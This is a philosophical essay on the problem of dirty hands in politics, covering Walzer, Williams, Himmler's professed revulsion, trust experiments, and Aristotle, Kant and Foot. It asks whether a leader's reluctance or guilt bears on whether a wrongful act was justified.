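The floodgate official can pay the farmer for his crops, but political leaders sometimes have to decide whether to do things that are much harder to make up for, such as torturing a prisoner or bombing a city. Some philosophers think that such an act can be both justified and wrong. They call this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In the play, the Communist leader Hoederer says that he has plunged his hands in filth and blood up to the elbows, and asks whether anyone can govern innocently.

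The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its modern form in *Political Action* (1973). Hoederer, a character in Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, asks whether anyone can govern innocently, and Walzer answers that nobody can. He argues that an act of government may be exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong. Walzer also attaches great importance to the leader's reluctance beforehand and guilt afterwards, so it is easy to read him as saying that these feelings help to justify the act.

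### The ward boss and the hidden bombs

In Walzer's first case, a principled candidate is running in an election that he ought to win. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss (a local politician who controls votes) that involves granting contracts for building schools over the next four years. The candidate is extremely reluctant even to consider the deal, and puts off his aides when they remind him of it.

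If the candidate is reluctant only because bargaining with this man makes him feel unclean, Walzer says, his reluctance "isn't very interesting", because feelings by themselves are not important. But the candidate may also have reasons. Some people support him because they believe he would never make such a deal. He may suspect that his own career tempts him more than the cause does. Making deals now might prevent him from achieving what makes the campaign worthwhile. Or he may just think that the deal is dishonest and therefore wrong.

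These scruples show that he is a good man. Walzer nevertheless hopes that he will overcome them, and wants him in particular to make the deal because he has them. Walzer writes that we know the candidate is doing right "because he knows he is doing wrong". This remark comes closer than anything else in the paper to making reluctance part of the justification, but it is about how we know that the deal is right. A man who hates corrupt deals is unlikely to make one for a trivial gain, so his making this one is some evidence that the election is important. If the election were unimportant, his scruples would not make the deal right.

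Walzer worries that readers are too used to political deals to be troubled by one, so his second case is more dramatic. A politician comes to power during a long colonial war by promising peace and decolonisation. He travels to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds a terrorist campaign under way there. His side is holding a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The bombs will go off within twenty-four hours. The politician believes torture is always wrong, and often said so in his campaign, but he orders the prisoner's torture to save the people in the buildings.

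Walzer assumes that this was the right choice, which many people would deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the philosopher Henry Shue once allowed that torture might be permissible in extreme circumstances, but later dismissed stories about ticking bombs as "dreamland". If Walzer's assumption is false, the politician simply did wrong, and his guilt doesn't change that.

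### Augustine's melancholy soldier

Walzer thinks the politician should do more than feel very bad about the torture. He contrasts the politician with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who understands that his war is just and that killing is terrible even in a just war. Augustine thought such killing was sad but not wrong, so the soldier has reason to grieve but not to feel guilty. The politician, however, believes that torture is wrong, and sadness alone is not an adequate response to what Walzer calls a moral crime. He should acknowledge his guilt and bear it, and perhaps repent and do penance.

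The soldier and the politician both act with a heavy heart, and the soldier may well be the more miserable of the two, but they differ in what they believe about their acts. Walzer says that a good politician will feel guilty, meaning that he will believe he *is* guilty. Walzer also mentions an intermediate view, held by the fourth-century bishop Basil the Great. Basil did not regard killing in war as murder, but said that soldiers with unclean hands should perhaps abstain from communion for three years. Walzer takes this uncleanness to be a kind of impurity, close to guilt but not the same.

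Walzer thinks a politician's willingness to bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is "not too good for politics" and also good enough for it. A man who was only moral would not have dirtied his hands, and one who was only a politician would pretend that he hadn't.

### Whether guilt is merely useful

A utilitarian can object that the politician has nothing to feel guilty about, because he made a hard decision correctly, and that perhaps we should honour him for it. Walzer considers three versions of this objection.

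On the first view, a leader should judge every choice by its immediate circumstances, including the alternatives, what he knows and the likely consequences. Someone brought up to decide this way would have no inhibitions to overcome. He could make a serious mistake, but as long as he calculated in good faith, he could not commit a crime. Walzer finds this picture of moral life improbable, because we share moral rules with other people, constantly come up against them, and have to explain ourselves when we break them.

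The second version accepts rules but treats them as guidelines that summarise past calculations. They save time in ordinary cases and signal that unusual ones need careful thought. A leader who rightly breaks one after such thought might even feel proud, since many people would only have worried. Walzer replies that we do not defend ourselves as if rules were guidelines, because we usually offer an excuse along with the justification. Hamlet tells his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind." "I must be cruel" is an excuse, because it admits the cruelty and suggests that he has no choice. "Only to be kind" is a justification, but not complete enough for him to deny being cruel.

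Walzer may be right about how people talk, but a utilitarian can say that they were brought up to talk this way, and that this upbringing is good. This is the third version, which Walzer takes from the philosopher R. M. Hare. If people broke moral rules whenever their calculations seemed to favour it, the results might be very bad. It is better if they value the rules more highly than the calculations warrant and feel guilty about breaking them, even when breaking them is right. A leader with this disposition will order torture only when a disaster is imminent and almost certain.

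Walzer answers that a person who is convinced only that guilt is useful is unlikely to feel it. Suppose a philosopher explains Hare's theory to the politician who ordered the torture. The politician will go on feeling guilty if he rejects the theory, because he thinks he did wrong. If he accepts it, he will conclude that he did nothing wrong and his guilt will fade, though Walzer allows that some people might go on feeling a "superstitious anxiety". So the more fully leaders accept the theory, the less likely they are to feel the guilt that Hare recommends.

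Walzer shows that a leader can't adopt guilt as a technique for making better decisions, because to feel guilty he has to think that he did something wrong. This doesn't prove that he is guilty, since a false belief can be useful, and a utilitarian could hope without contradiction that politicians never become utilitarians.

Walzer also discusses the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's suggestion that a leader feels guilty because he doesn't know how things will turn out. On this view, if the torture saves the people in the buildings, he can stop feeling guilty, and if it doesn't, he has committed a crime. Walzer agrees that success would be a relief, but sees no reason why a good man who knows he did wrong should then think himself justified. He thinks the leader might be absolved by the victims, but not by how things turn out.

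### Two firing squads

If the utilitarians are right, the politician who feels guilty is innocent, and we should help him stop suffering. Walzer uses the example of two firing squads to show when this is the right response.

The first squad carries out an execution that we are to assume is not wrong. Some of the rifles contain blanks, and none of the men know whether theirs does. The inhibition against killing is so strong that the men may feel guilty even though they believe they are doing right, and the blanks make the guilt easier to bear. Walzer approves of the trick because each time it works, one fewer innocent person suffers.

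In the second case, a man believes that capital punishment is wrong, or that this prisoner is innocent, and we assume he is right. He joins the firing squad anyway for an overriding political or moral reason. If his objection to the execution is serious, he *knows* that he is guilty even though some of the rifles hold blanks, so taking comfort in the blanks would show that his objection wasn't serious.

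The two men may feel equally wretched, so we can't tell from the strength of the feeling who has done wrong. Guilt should be soothed if it has no belief behind it, but not if it rests on a true belief. If opening the floodgate wrongs nobody, any guilt the reluctant official feels is like the first squad's, and her friends could reasonably try to talk her out of it.

The second case does more to illustrate Walzer's position than to support it. He stipulates that the execution is wrong and that the man has an overriding reason to take part, but declines to suggest one. Someone who doubts that an act can be both wrong and the right choice will doubt that the case is possible.

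### The price of political crimes

Walzer thinks private guilt is not enough. He compares three traditions of thought about leaders with dirty hands. The first comes from Niccolò Machiavelli, who taught that rulers must learn "how not to be good" and promised power and glory to those who do it successfully. Machiavelli doesn't describe how such a ruler feels about himself, but Walzer thinks modern readers want "a record of his anguish".

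In his essay "Politics as a Vocation", the German sociologist Max Weber describes a good leader who uses violence to do good, knows that he is giving up his soul by doing so, and suffers for it ever after. Walzer calls this figure a suffering servant. The servant lies, intrigues and sends men to their deaths with a heavy heart, and tells us that we can't know how much he suffers. Walzer agrees that we can't, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". We suspect the servant of masochism or hypocrisy, often wrongly but not always.

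A suffering servant is dangerous even if he is sincere, because the only limit on his crimes is how much suffering he can endure. A leader who could bear enough remorse could order one torture after another. Walzer thinks the limit should be how much suffering the rest of us can endure. If the leader's anguish counted in favour of a harm, the harm would become too easy to justify, just as it would if the official's dread counted.

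Walzer therefore prefers a third tradition, which he traces to the Catholic Church and illustrates with Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*. Its heroes are Russian terrorists who kill for their cause and accept execution for the killings. Walzer finds this extreme but thinks a sensible doctrine lies behind it. A leader with dirty hands "commits a determinate crime" and must undergo a determinate penalty, after which his hands are as clean as human hands can be. A public penalty confirms that the act was wrong. It also ends the leader's guilt, which matters because we don't want rulers who think they have lost their souls.

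Walzer's model is civil disobedience, in which people break the law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. The state punishes them, but there is nobody to punish a leader who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state. Walzer admits that he knows of no authority that could do it, except a priest hearing confession.

Some critics think it would be wrong to punish the leader even if somebody could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels, who object to penalising people for doing what they had to do. If the citizens wanted the torture, singling out the leader also looks hypocritical. Walzer himself says we can't penalise leaders without getting our own hands dirty, and that we must then find some way to bear a penalty too. This threatens a regress, since whoever penalises us will presumably have dirty hands as well.

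### The charge of incoherence

Many philosophers think the idea of dirty hands is confused, because it implies that the same act is both right and wrong. Stephen de Wijze (2022), in *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?*, sets out their argument in order to answer it. Considerations for and against an act can outweigh one another, but an all-things-considered judgement already includes them all, so nothing is left to outweigh it. If the politician ought to order the torture, all things considered, then the case against torture has already been outweighed. Adding that the order is still wrong seems to make a second overall judgement that contradicts the first.

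The best-known critic, Kai Nielsen, concludes that someone who chooses the lesser of two evils does no wrong, even if the act would normally be horribly wrong. He will probably feel guilty, but Nielsen thinks that feeling does not make him guilty. Nielsen also thinks it is hard enough for a leader to identify the lesser evil and bring himself to do it without philosophers adding a confused dilemma.

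De Wijze replies that defenders of dirty hands don't make two overall judgements. He relies on Michael Stocker's idea that some considerations count twice. The torture counts once when the politician works out which option is the lesser evil, and again as a wrong to the prisoner, which remains after the decision even though it no longer bears on what the politician should do. Most defeated considerations, such as a promised trip to the park that can wait, do not count twice. De Wijze contrasts them with a police chief who threatens a kidnapper with torture to save a child. He thinks the threat would leave a serious moral remainder even if it were justified.

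In *Dirty Hands Defended*, Eggert (2023) recounts a similar case from Frankfurt in 2002. The deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, ordered his subordinates to threaten a man who had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy and would not reveal where the boy was.

Eggert's answer to the charge of incoherence is clearer than Stocker's because it identifies who is wronged. Suppose you are permitted to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Your permission comes from the good of saving the five, which has nothing to do with the one person's right not to be killed. You infringe that right permissibly, but it still holds, so you wrong the person who dies. Eggert infers that agents with dirty hands may owe apologies or compensation. These have an advantage over Walzer's penance because they are addressed to the people who were wronged.

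One can consistently say that an act is permissible overall and that it wrongs somebody. But Nielsen could agree that the state should compensate the prisoner and still decline to call the order wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers another way to avoid the contradiction, which is to say that torture is morally wrong but that a non-moral necessity sometimes overrides morality. This is coherent, but it needs an explanation of why anything should override morality. It also doesn't help someone who asks whether the order was *morally* justified.

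### Tragic-remorse

De Wijze thinks none of the usual terms fits what a good person with dirty hands should feel. Regret and agent-regret are too weak, because the politician did more than cause a harm, while ordinary remorse suggests he had no justification. In an earlier paper, *Tragic-Remorse* (2005), de Wijze proposed a separate emotion that combines remorse for the wrong with a recognition of the tragic circumstances that made it necessary. A person who feels it thinks of himself as morally polluted, and wants to justify himself to those affected and repair what he can.

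De Wijze also uses this emotion as evidence. He thinks the theoretical arguments about whether dirty hands are possible are inconclusive, and that our experience of such situations should decide the question. This is a version of the argument that infers wrongdoing from fitting distress, and it has the same weakness. Eggert, who also believes in dirty hands, warns against treating emotions as a sign of whether an act was permissible, since they may be mistaken. Walzer's first firing squad, whose feelings of guilt are mistaken, supports the warning.

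### Whether leaders ought to suffer

Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, accepts that politicians must get their hands dirty but denies that good ones must suffer for it. If politics regularly requires immoral acts, a leader who agonises over each one is likely to become numb or to leave. Tillyris mentions Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying he was torn between living as a faithful Christian and leading a party.

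Tillyris's model of a good politician is Sartre's character Hoederer, who lies when he must and is calm about it, though he knows the harm it does. Tillyris borrows the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's distinction between guilty knowledge and guilty feelings. An experienced politician knows that he will often have to choose the lesser of two evils, and he can acknowledge the evil he chose without anguish. Tillyris suspects that philosophers expect inner conflict to be painful because they have inherited Plato's view that a healthy soul is harmonious. Other people may find conflict normal, or even invigorating.

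Tillyris's real-life example is Winston Churchill, who wrote during the Second World War of the need for an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by bombers on Germany. He presents Churchill as calm but aware of the moral costs. Yet in an endnote he quotes Alex Bellamy's observation that nothing indicates Churchill had moral concerns about terror-bombing at the beginning of the campaign. If Bellamy is right, Churchill is a poor example of guilty knowledge, and his case helps explain why people distrust calm leaders.

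Tillyris is still right that acknowledging a wrong is different from feeling pain over it. A calm leader can admit what he did to the prisoner, compensate him and refuse to order torture when less is at stake. But outsiders will find it hard to tell him apart from a leader who doesn't care. Anguish is useful to them as a sign that a leader cares, and Bernard Williams hoped that reluctant politicians would also be less likely to commit such wrongs unnecessarily. Neither point bears on whether this order was justified.

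### What the guilt does

In Walzer's argument, the politician's guilt is evidence that he is a good man, and by feeling it he acknowledges that the rule against torture still stands although he has overridden it. His guilt isn't what makes the order right. Suppose a cynic in the same office gave the same order to save the same people and felt no guilt. Walzer would think much less of him, and might want him punished more severely. But nothing in Walzer's argument implies that the cynic should have let the bombs go off.

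Walzer's later work supports the same conclusion. He came to think that leaders may dirty their hands only when the survival of their whole community is at stake. By that standard, neither the deal with the ward boss nor the torture is justified. The candidate and the politician have the same scruples as in 1973, but Walzer judges their acts differently because he now requires higher stakes.

Guilt could not remove the wrong. If feeling guilty made the order innocent, the politician would have nothing to feel guilty about. Once he understood this, his guilt would fade, as it does for the leader who believes that guilt is merely useful.

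## Reluctance as a check on judgement

Anguish can't make a wrongful order right, but a leader who feels none may give more wrongful orders. Williams argues in *Politics and Moral Character* that only politicians who are reluctant to commit necessary wrongs are likely to hold back from unnecessary ones. He doesn't want politicians to suffer for the sake of it, and writes that "Sackcloth is not suitable dress for politicians", least of all for successful ones.

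Williams is mostly concerned with shabbier acts than the torture that Walzer's politician orders. His examples include lying, breaking promises, joining forces with distasteful people and, in high enough office, coercion up to blackmail. He contrasts these with breaking a routine promise in order to save a drowning child. Unease about that would be unreasonable, and the other person has no complaint once the rescuer has explained. But if a minister has to mislead an ally to get an important bill passed, the ally can justly complain, even if misleading him was clearly the right choice. Williams would worry about a minister who thought this complaint was a misunderstanding.

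Politicians can also easily overestimate the case for such acts. The benefits are often very large, or politicians can readily think they are, so even a small chance of achieving them can seem to justify a great deal. Politicians may then violate people's rights "for the sake of an outside chance".

### Why Williams wants reluctant politicians

Williams's main reason is that no disposition consists simply in getting it right every time. A minister can't simply resolve to lie only when lying is necessary, because she has to judge when that is. Her judgement depends on habits of feeling, which affect how much weight she gives a moral objection. In a group, it also depends on what the members expect of one another. If a cabinet would think it insane to suggest having an opponent killed, nobody suggests it, and the cabinet never has to consider it. Williams calls a habit of reluctance "an essential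 obstacle against the happy acceptance of the intolerable".

Williams also thinks that reluctance is the correct reaction to a necessary but disagreeable act, because something about the act is still morally wrong. By reluctance he means both hesitation before reaching a conclusion and disquiet on reaching it. The minister who misleads her ally is right to be troubled, since she is wronging him. He thinks this helps to explain why the habit of reluctance is valuable. Someone who notices what is wrong with a necessary lie is also likely to notice what is wrong with an unnecessary one.

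A utilitarian can accept that reluctance improves judgement. If reluctant ministers tell fewer pointless lies, their reluctance has good consequences. Hare thought much the same about a leader's guilt over breaking moral rules. According to Williams, a utilitarian can't accept that reluctance is correct when the lie is necessary. Utilitarians count harms such as the ally's unhappiness when working out what to do, but they have no concept of a specifically *moral* cost that remains after the calculation. A utilitarian could reply that it makes sense to be sorry about the ally's unhappiness. But that is sorrow about a loss, and Williams thinks the ally also has a grievance.

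The claim about judgement doesn't depend on the claim about moral cost. Even if the minister's disquiet is mistaken when she is right to lie, it may prevent many lies on other occasions. Neither claim makes her reluctance part of what justifies the necessary lie. The first concerns how often people like her judge correctly, while the second assumes that the lie is justified and describes how she should feel about it.

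### What an observer can infer

Some invented numbers show how reluctance can be evidence that an act was justified. Suppose two officials each receive 100 proposals to override somebody's rights. Twenty are necessary, and only those are justified. The reluctant official carries out 90% of the necessary proposals and 10% of the others. The eager official carries out all the necessary ones and 60% of the others.

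| Official | Necessary proposals carried out | Unnecessary proposals carried out | Share of acts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 26, or about 69% |
| Eager | 20 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 20 of 68, or about 29% |

If all you know is that an official overrode someone's rights, you should be much more confident that the act was justified when the official was the reluctant one than when it was the eager one. The odds that a proposal is necessary start at 1 to 4. The reluctant official is nine times as likely to carry out a necessary proposal as an unnecessary one, so her decision to act raises the odds to 9 to 4. The eager official is only five-thirds as likely to carry out a necessary proposal as an unnecessary one, so his decision raises them only to 5 to 12.

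The reluctant official turns down two necessary proposals that her colleague would have carried out, but she avoids 40 unnecessary acts. She therefore does better than he does unless failing to carry out a necessary act is, on average, more than 20 times as bad as carrying out an unnecessary one. That is unlikely for everyday political lies, but it could be true of a floodgate that protects a large town by flooding one farm, in which case the town might sensibly prefer the eager official.

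The figures also depend on how many proposals are really necessary. The political theorist Edward Hall stresses in *Seductions of Power* (2026) how often people in politics falsely claim that an act is necessary. If only 2 of every 100 proposals were necessary and the officials otherwise behaved as before, about 16% of the reluctant official's acts would be justified, against 3% of the eager official's. Her reluctance would still be evidence in her favour, but most of her acts would be wrong.

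The comparison so far assumes that both officials receive the same proposals, which favours the eager one. If Williams is right about groups, people will suggest things to him that they wouldn't dare mention to her. Suppose they bring him another 100 proposals, none of them necessary, and he carries out 60% of those too. Then only 20 of his 128 acts are justified, or about 16%.

### When the facts are known

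Now suppose an inquiry establishes whether one of these acts was necessary. If it was necessary, it was justified, since all 18 of the reluctant official's necessary acts and all 20 of the eager official's were. If it was unnecessary, it was unjustified, whichever official did it. Once the investigators know whether the act was necessary, they learn nothing more about whether it was justified by finding out which official did it.

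Real inquiries rarely have all the facts. The file might show that the river was rising but not whether the official asked about another gate. Her reluctance would still be useful evidence, because a reluctant person is more likely to have asked. But if a clerk later found a note of the telephone call in which she asked, the inquiry could rely on the note instead of her reluctance.

This result depends on the assumption that an act is justified if and only if it is necessary. Someone who thinks that justification also requires reluctance will reject the assumption, so the calculation doesn't refute them. But it offers another explanation of why reluctance seems to matter. We usually hear about other people's acts without knowing all the facts, and in that position it is reasonable to trust a reluctant official more.

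The official's habit of reluctance is evidence that the acts she approves are justified, but her feelings about a particular act can be evidence against it. If she dislikes all such acts but finds one unusually hard to approve, the case against it may have been unusually strong. Someone who hears that she agonised over it learns that a careful person approved the act, but also that she may have thought the decision was close.

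Evidence about character is most useful before anyone knows the facts, when we are deciding whom to put in office. Williams is interested in this decision, and asks which features of a political system will attract people who are effective but still find disagreeable acts disagreeable. Systems without an orderly succession, for example, tend to select for ruthlessness. He is less sure than many people that constant publicity helps, because it also encourages hypocrisy.

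Williams even rejects the principle that you are not justified in ordering something unless you would be prepared to do it yourself, though that principle seems to guard against leaders who leave violence to others. His reason is that a politician who was prepared to carry out the violence personally might be "far too willing to order it".

### When reluctant people refuse to do what is necessary

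In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams considers a case in which I can either kill a man myself or refuse, knowing that somebody else will then kill him along with several others. A utilitarian can regard my distaste for killing him as "a reassuring sign of good character" but will say that it is not an adequate reason to refuse here.

Williams objects that a disposition such as generosity is a pattern of feeling, thought and action, and that people can't keep it while setting it aside whenever a calculation requires. If we want people to have such dispositions, we have to accept that they will sometimes fail to do what utilitarianism demands. Similarly, we can't realistically expect the reluctant official to carry out every necessary proposal while remaining just as resistant to unnecessary ones.

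Williams then questions the distinction between judging an act and judging the agent. Suppose someone refuses because of a disposition that is good for him to have, and anyone with that disposition would have refused. Williams asks what calling the refusal wrong adds. Calling it wrong can't mean that the man would have acted differently if he had been better placed to deliberate, because he deliberated just as someone like him does. It also can't mean that we should bring people up not to make this mistake. A utilitarian who calls the refusal wrong must admit that it is good that people sometimes do the wrong thing.

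This position is uncomfortable but not contradictory. When the reluctant official turns down a necessary proposal, we can say who suffered because of her mistake. We can also be glad she is in office, because she turned down 72 unnecessary proposals. To do both, we must judge her refusal separately from her character. Williams is right, though, that we may be unable to correct her mistakes without changing the character we value.

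This defence doesn't apply to all reluctance. Williams recognises squeamishness as a kind of weakness. Suppose a squeamish official rejects half of what the eager official would have done, whether or not it is necessary. She carries out 10 necessary acts and 24 unnecessary ones, and leaves 10 necessary things undone. She wrongs fewer people than he does, but about 29% of her acts are justified, the same share as his. Her reluctance is no evidence of whether a given act was justified, because it doesn't depend on the merits of the proposal.

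Prejudice can distort reluctance too. An official who dreads flooding her friends' land but cares little about strangers will be careful only when her friends' land is at risk.

Reluctance can also be a form of vanity. Williams thinks people are morally self-indulgent when they care more about their own virtue than about those it is supposed to benefit. He distinguishes acting out of great love for Isolde from acting out of concern for one's image of oneself as a great Tristan. An official might refuse to flood a farm mainly because she likes to think of herself as someone who never would, or she might flood it and treasure her own anguish, in either case thinking more about herself than about the farmer.

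### Himmler's revulsion

Heinrich Himmler is a disturbing example for anyone inclined to trust people who find it hard to do harm. As head of the SS, he ran the Nazi concentration camps and was responsible for the murder of millions of Jews. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) argues that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it on principle.

Bennett quotes a speech to SS generals in which Himmler said that most of them knew what it meant to see 500 or 1,000 corpses lying side by side. He praised them for having "stuck it out" while remaining "decent fellows", and called this a page of glory in German history. He later boasted that his men had kept to a narrow path between becoming heartless ruffians and going soft and having nervous breakdowns. He told his physician, Felix Kersten, that the killing would be a great burden for him. Himmler suffered from nausea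 and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a division in Himmler's mind.

Himmler had obvious reasons to flatter his generals and himself, so his speeches are weak evidence of what any of them felt. But even if Bennett is right about him, his revulsion did nothing to justify the murders and didn't stop him from ordering them. In the invented example, an official who feels sick about every proposal but approves the same ones as the eager official is also justified in about 29% of his acts.

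Williams claims that people have little chance of refraining from unnecessary wrongs unless they are reluctant. Himmler's case is consistent with this, because the claim allows that some reluctant people will commit such wrongs anyway. But his case does show how someone can feel reluctance without ever treating it as an objection. Himmler saw revulsion as a test of strength, so the worse the killing felt, the more glorious he thought it was to have gone through with it.

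The writer Ariel Dorfman, whom Hall quotes, similarly observes that torturers generally think of themselves as patriots who get their hands dirty, and perhaps lose some sleep, to protect everyone else. Hall thinks the theory of dirty hands is seductive in the same way because it presents a leader who does wrong for the public good as a kind of martyr, a role that might attract a vain politician.

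Hall therefore wants politicians to doubt in each case that violence is necessary, as well as feel its moral cost. If security officials recommend torturing a prisoner and insist that this time it is necessary, a responsible leader should remember that other leaders have heard the same thing and been misled. An official who feels wretched but believes every briefing will approve the same acts as an eager colleague. Questioning the briefings, even calmly, may lead an official to reject most of the proposals.

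A cheerful official might therefore be as reliable as a reluctant one, provided he was sceptical enough. Williams would probably answer that people don't stay sceptical for long about things that don't trouble them. That is plausible, but it is a psychological claim, and his essay contains no data to support it.

Bennett draws a more limited lesson from Himmler. He thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when his experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. But Bennett doesn't give his sympathies "a blank cheque". A mother who keeps her sick child from the doctor because the child is screaming may be wrong. Bennett also thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that someone who saw ghastly things in that war should not have become a pacifist because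 of them. Strong reluctance is a reason to re-examine a principle, but the principle may turn out to be right.

### Whom people trust

Psychologists have studied whether people treat moral decisions as signs of good character. Most of their experiments compare someone who would sacrifice one person to save several with someone who would not, so they test reactions to refusal more than to reluctance. Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum (2013) found that observers rated those who refused as having more empathy and better moral character. They also argued that people judge character separately from acts, so someone can look bad for doing what observers consider right.

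Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether people would act on such impressions when money was at stake. Their American participants learned how another person had judged a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. The participants then played a trust game with that person. One player decides how much of a sum of money to transfer, the experimenter multiplies the amount transferred, and the recipient decides how much to give back.

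In a version with 144 participants and real money, people transferred 59% of their money to someone who had rejected pushing the stranger and 40% to someone who had endorsed it. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests that people trust the endorser less because someone willing to break a moral rule when the results are good enough might also break one when dealing with them.

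Another of their experiments, with 292 participants, is closer to a test of reluctance. The other person reported that the decision had been either "very easy" or "very difficult". Participants rated people who endorsed pushing the stranger as more moral if those people said the decision had been very difficult. But reported difficulty had no significant effect on how much money participants transferred to them. The researchers were unsure whether the amount transferred was just a noisier measure or whether people rate others differently from how they treat them. When participants ranked possible partners, they preferred people who had rejected the push, but less strongly if the person who endorsed it had found the decision very difficult.

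Observers rated people who rejected the push slightly lower when they had found the decision difficult, although the difference was not statistically significant. Observers may care less about anguish itself than about whether someone feels bound by the rule against killing. Struggling to endorse the push suggests that the person does, whereas struggling to reject it might suggest that the person was tempted to push.

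People's reactions also depend on the kind of harm. Everett and colleagues gave 740 participants either the footbridge dilemma or one in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto a track with one worker. In the footbridge case, participants again transferred more to people who rejected the sacrifice. In the switch case, transfers did not differ significantly, and 64% of participants preferred to play with someone who *endorsed* diverting the trolley. The floodgate case is more like the switch case, since the official diverts a danger and doesn't use the farmer to stop it. Observers may therefore not particularly distrust someone who opens the floodgate.

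FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists Bostyn and Roets (2017) as a successful replication of the main finding. However, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reports some evidence that trust depends on the features of the dilemma, but a much stronger effect of participants' own moral views. Whether participants rejected or endorsed such sacrifices, they favoured others who shared their view. In the 2016 footbridge experiments, by contrast, participants who endorsed the push had mostly shown no preference. If trust largely follows agreement, someone who trusts a reluctant official may simply be recognising a person who shares their values.

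Protzko and Schooler (2023) question how well people separate acts from the people who do them. They found that the worse someone's past behaviour was, the less credit people gave them for a good act, but that bad acts seemed bad whoever did them. The glad official might therefore get less credit for saving the town if he already had a bad reputation.

All these experiments measure whom people trust, which may differ from who deserves trust. They also suggest that leaders can gain by looking troubled. Scientific American quotes David Pizarro, who co-wrote the 2016 study, as saying that people want a leader to have the right emotions about a hard decision, or "at least be really good at displaying" them. The more convincingly leaders can feign reluctance, the less we can infer from it. Suppose the eager official learns to look as pained as the reluctant one, so that observers can't tell them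 apart. Of the 94 acts the two carry out, 38 are justified, so an observer who sees a pained official should put the chance that the act was justified at about 40%, rather than 69%. The observer would learn more by finding out which proposals each official had turned down.

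## Moral credit for doing right reluctantly

People who agree that an act was right can still disagree about what philosophers call its moral worth, which is how much credit the agent deserves for it. Reluctance could raise or lower this credit. We sometimes admire people more, and sometimes less, because they found the right thing hard to do.

### Aristotle on virtue and self-control

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes the virtuous person from the self-controlled one (older translations say "continent"). Both do the right thing, but the self-controlled person has to resist strong desires to do something else. Suppose two people each give money to a friend in trouble. One would rather keep it and forces herself to hand it over, while the other sees that her friend needs it and is glad to help. Aristotle thinks virtue includes having the right desires and feelings, so the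 first person isn't yet generous, although she does what a generous person would do. He says nobody would call a man just if he didn't enjoy acting justly.

But Aristotle accepts that some virtuous acts are unpleasant. A brave man finds wounds and death painful, and the better his life is, the more it pains him to risk losing it. On Arpaly's reading of Aristotle, a man does not deserve full praise if he can defend his city only because he is drunk, pathologically fearless or too skilled a soldier to be frightened. Nor does a man who needs self-control to make himself fight, whereas the brave man fights because he fears disgrace more than death.

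So Aristotle objects to reluctance that comes from wanting the wrong things, or wanting them too much. A fully virtuous person can still feel pain at a real loss. The reluctant official's dread of ruining the farm is more like the brave man's pain than a miser's reluctance to give.

### Kant's philanthropist

Kant seems to take the opposite view in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He describes a sympathetic man who delights in making other people happy. Kant says that this man's kindness is right and deserves praise and encouragement, but has no true moral worth. He then supposes that the man's own grief has extinguished his sympathy. The man can still help people, and he rouses himself to do so simply because it is his duty. Kant says that his act now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant adds a second man, cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's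 suffering, who also helps from duty.

The psychologist Starmans (2017) describes a view associated with Kant on which an act is truly moral "only if it is not something you want to do". The poet Friedrich Schiller mocked this idea in an epigram in which a man worries that he isn't virtuous because he enjoys helping his friends, and a philosopher advises him to try to despise them.

Kant makes the narrower claim that moral worth depends on what moves the agent. He thinks sympathy leads to right acts only by chance. In Barbara Herman's example, a sympathetic person might help a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of a museum, and so help him steal a painting. Kant removes the philanthropist's sympathy to make it clear that duty moves him. Kant's example shows only that it is harder to tell whether someone who enjoys helping also acts from duty, not that he can't.

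Kant does not recommend reluctance either. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that we should cultivate our sympathy, and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves painful feelings. In an earlier reply to an essay by Schiller, he wrote that a cheerful heart is a sign of genuine virtue, and that a dejected one hides a hatred of the moral law. The grieving philanthropist cannot feel anything for people in trouble, but he has no wish to leave them there, so he is not reluctant in the usual sense.

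Aristotle and Kant agree that it is better to do right gladly, but they disagree about why. Aristotle thinks the right feelings are part of virtue, whereas Kant thinks they are welcome but don't give the act its moral worth.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Philippa Foot tried to reconcile these views in the title essay of *Virtues and Vices* (1978). She noticed that we tend to think people show more virtue when they find it hard to act well, but also that they show less. Her solution is to ask what makes it hard. A man's temptation to steal suggests that he isn't completely honest, since we say of a thoroughly honest man that stealing never entered his head. But if his poverty makes stealing more tempting, it is more virtuous of him to act honestly.

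Similarly, helping tests a person's charity when it requires a great sacrifice or when the person in need is a rival. But Foot thinks that among people who face the same test, those who help easily show the most charity, because the sympathy that makes helping easy is part of the virtue. So people earn extra credit for overcoming the obstacle, not for suffering as they do it.

Suppose two people each find a wallet full of cash and reluctantly return it. The first is well off and greedy. He deserves some credit for resisting the temptation, but less than someone in his position who never thought of keeping the money. The second can't pay her rent. She deserves more credit than a rich person would, even if she had returned the wallet without reluctance.

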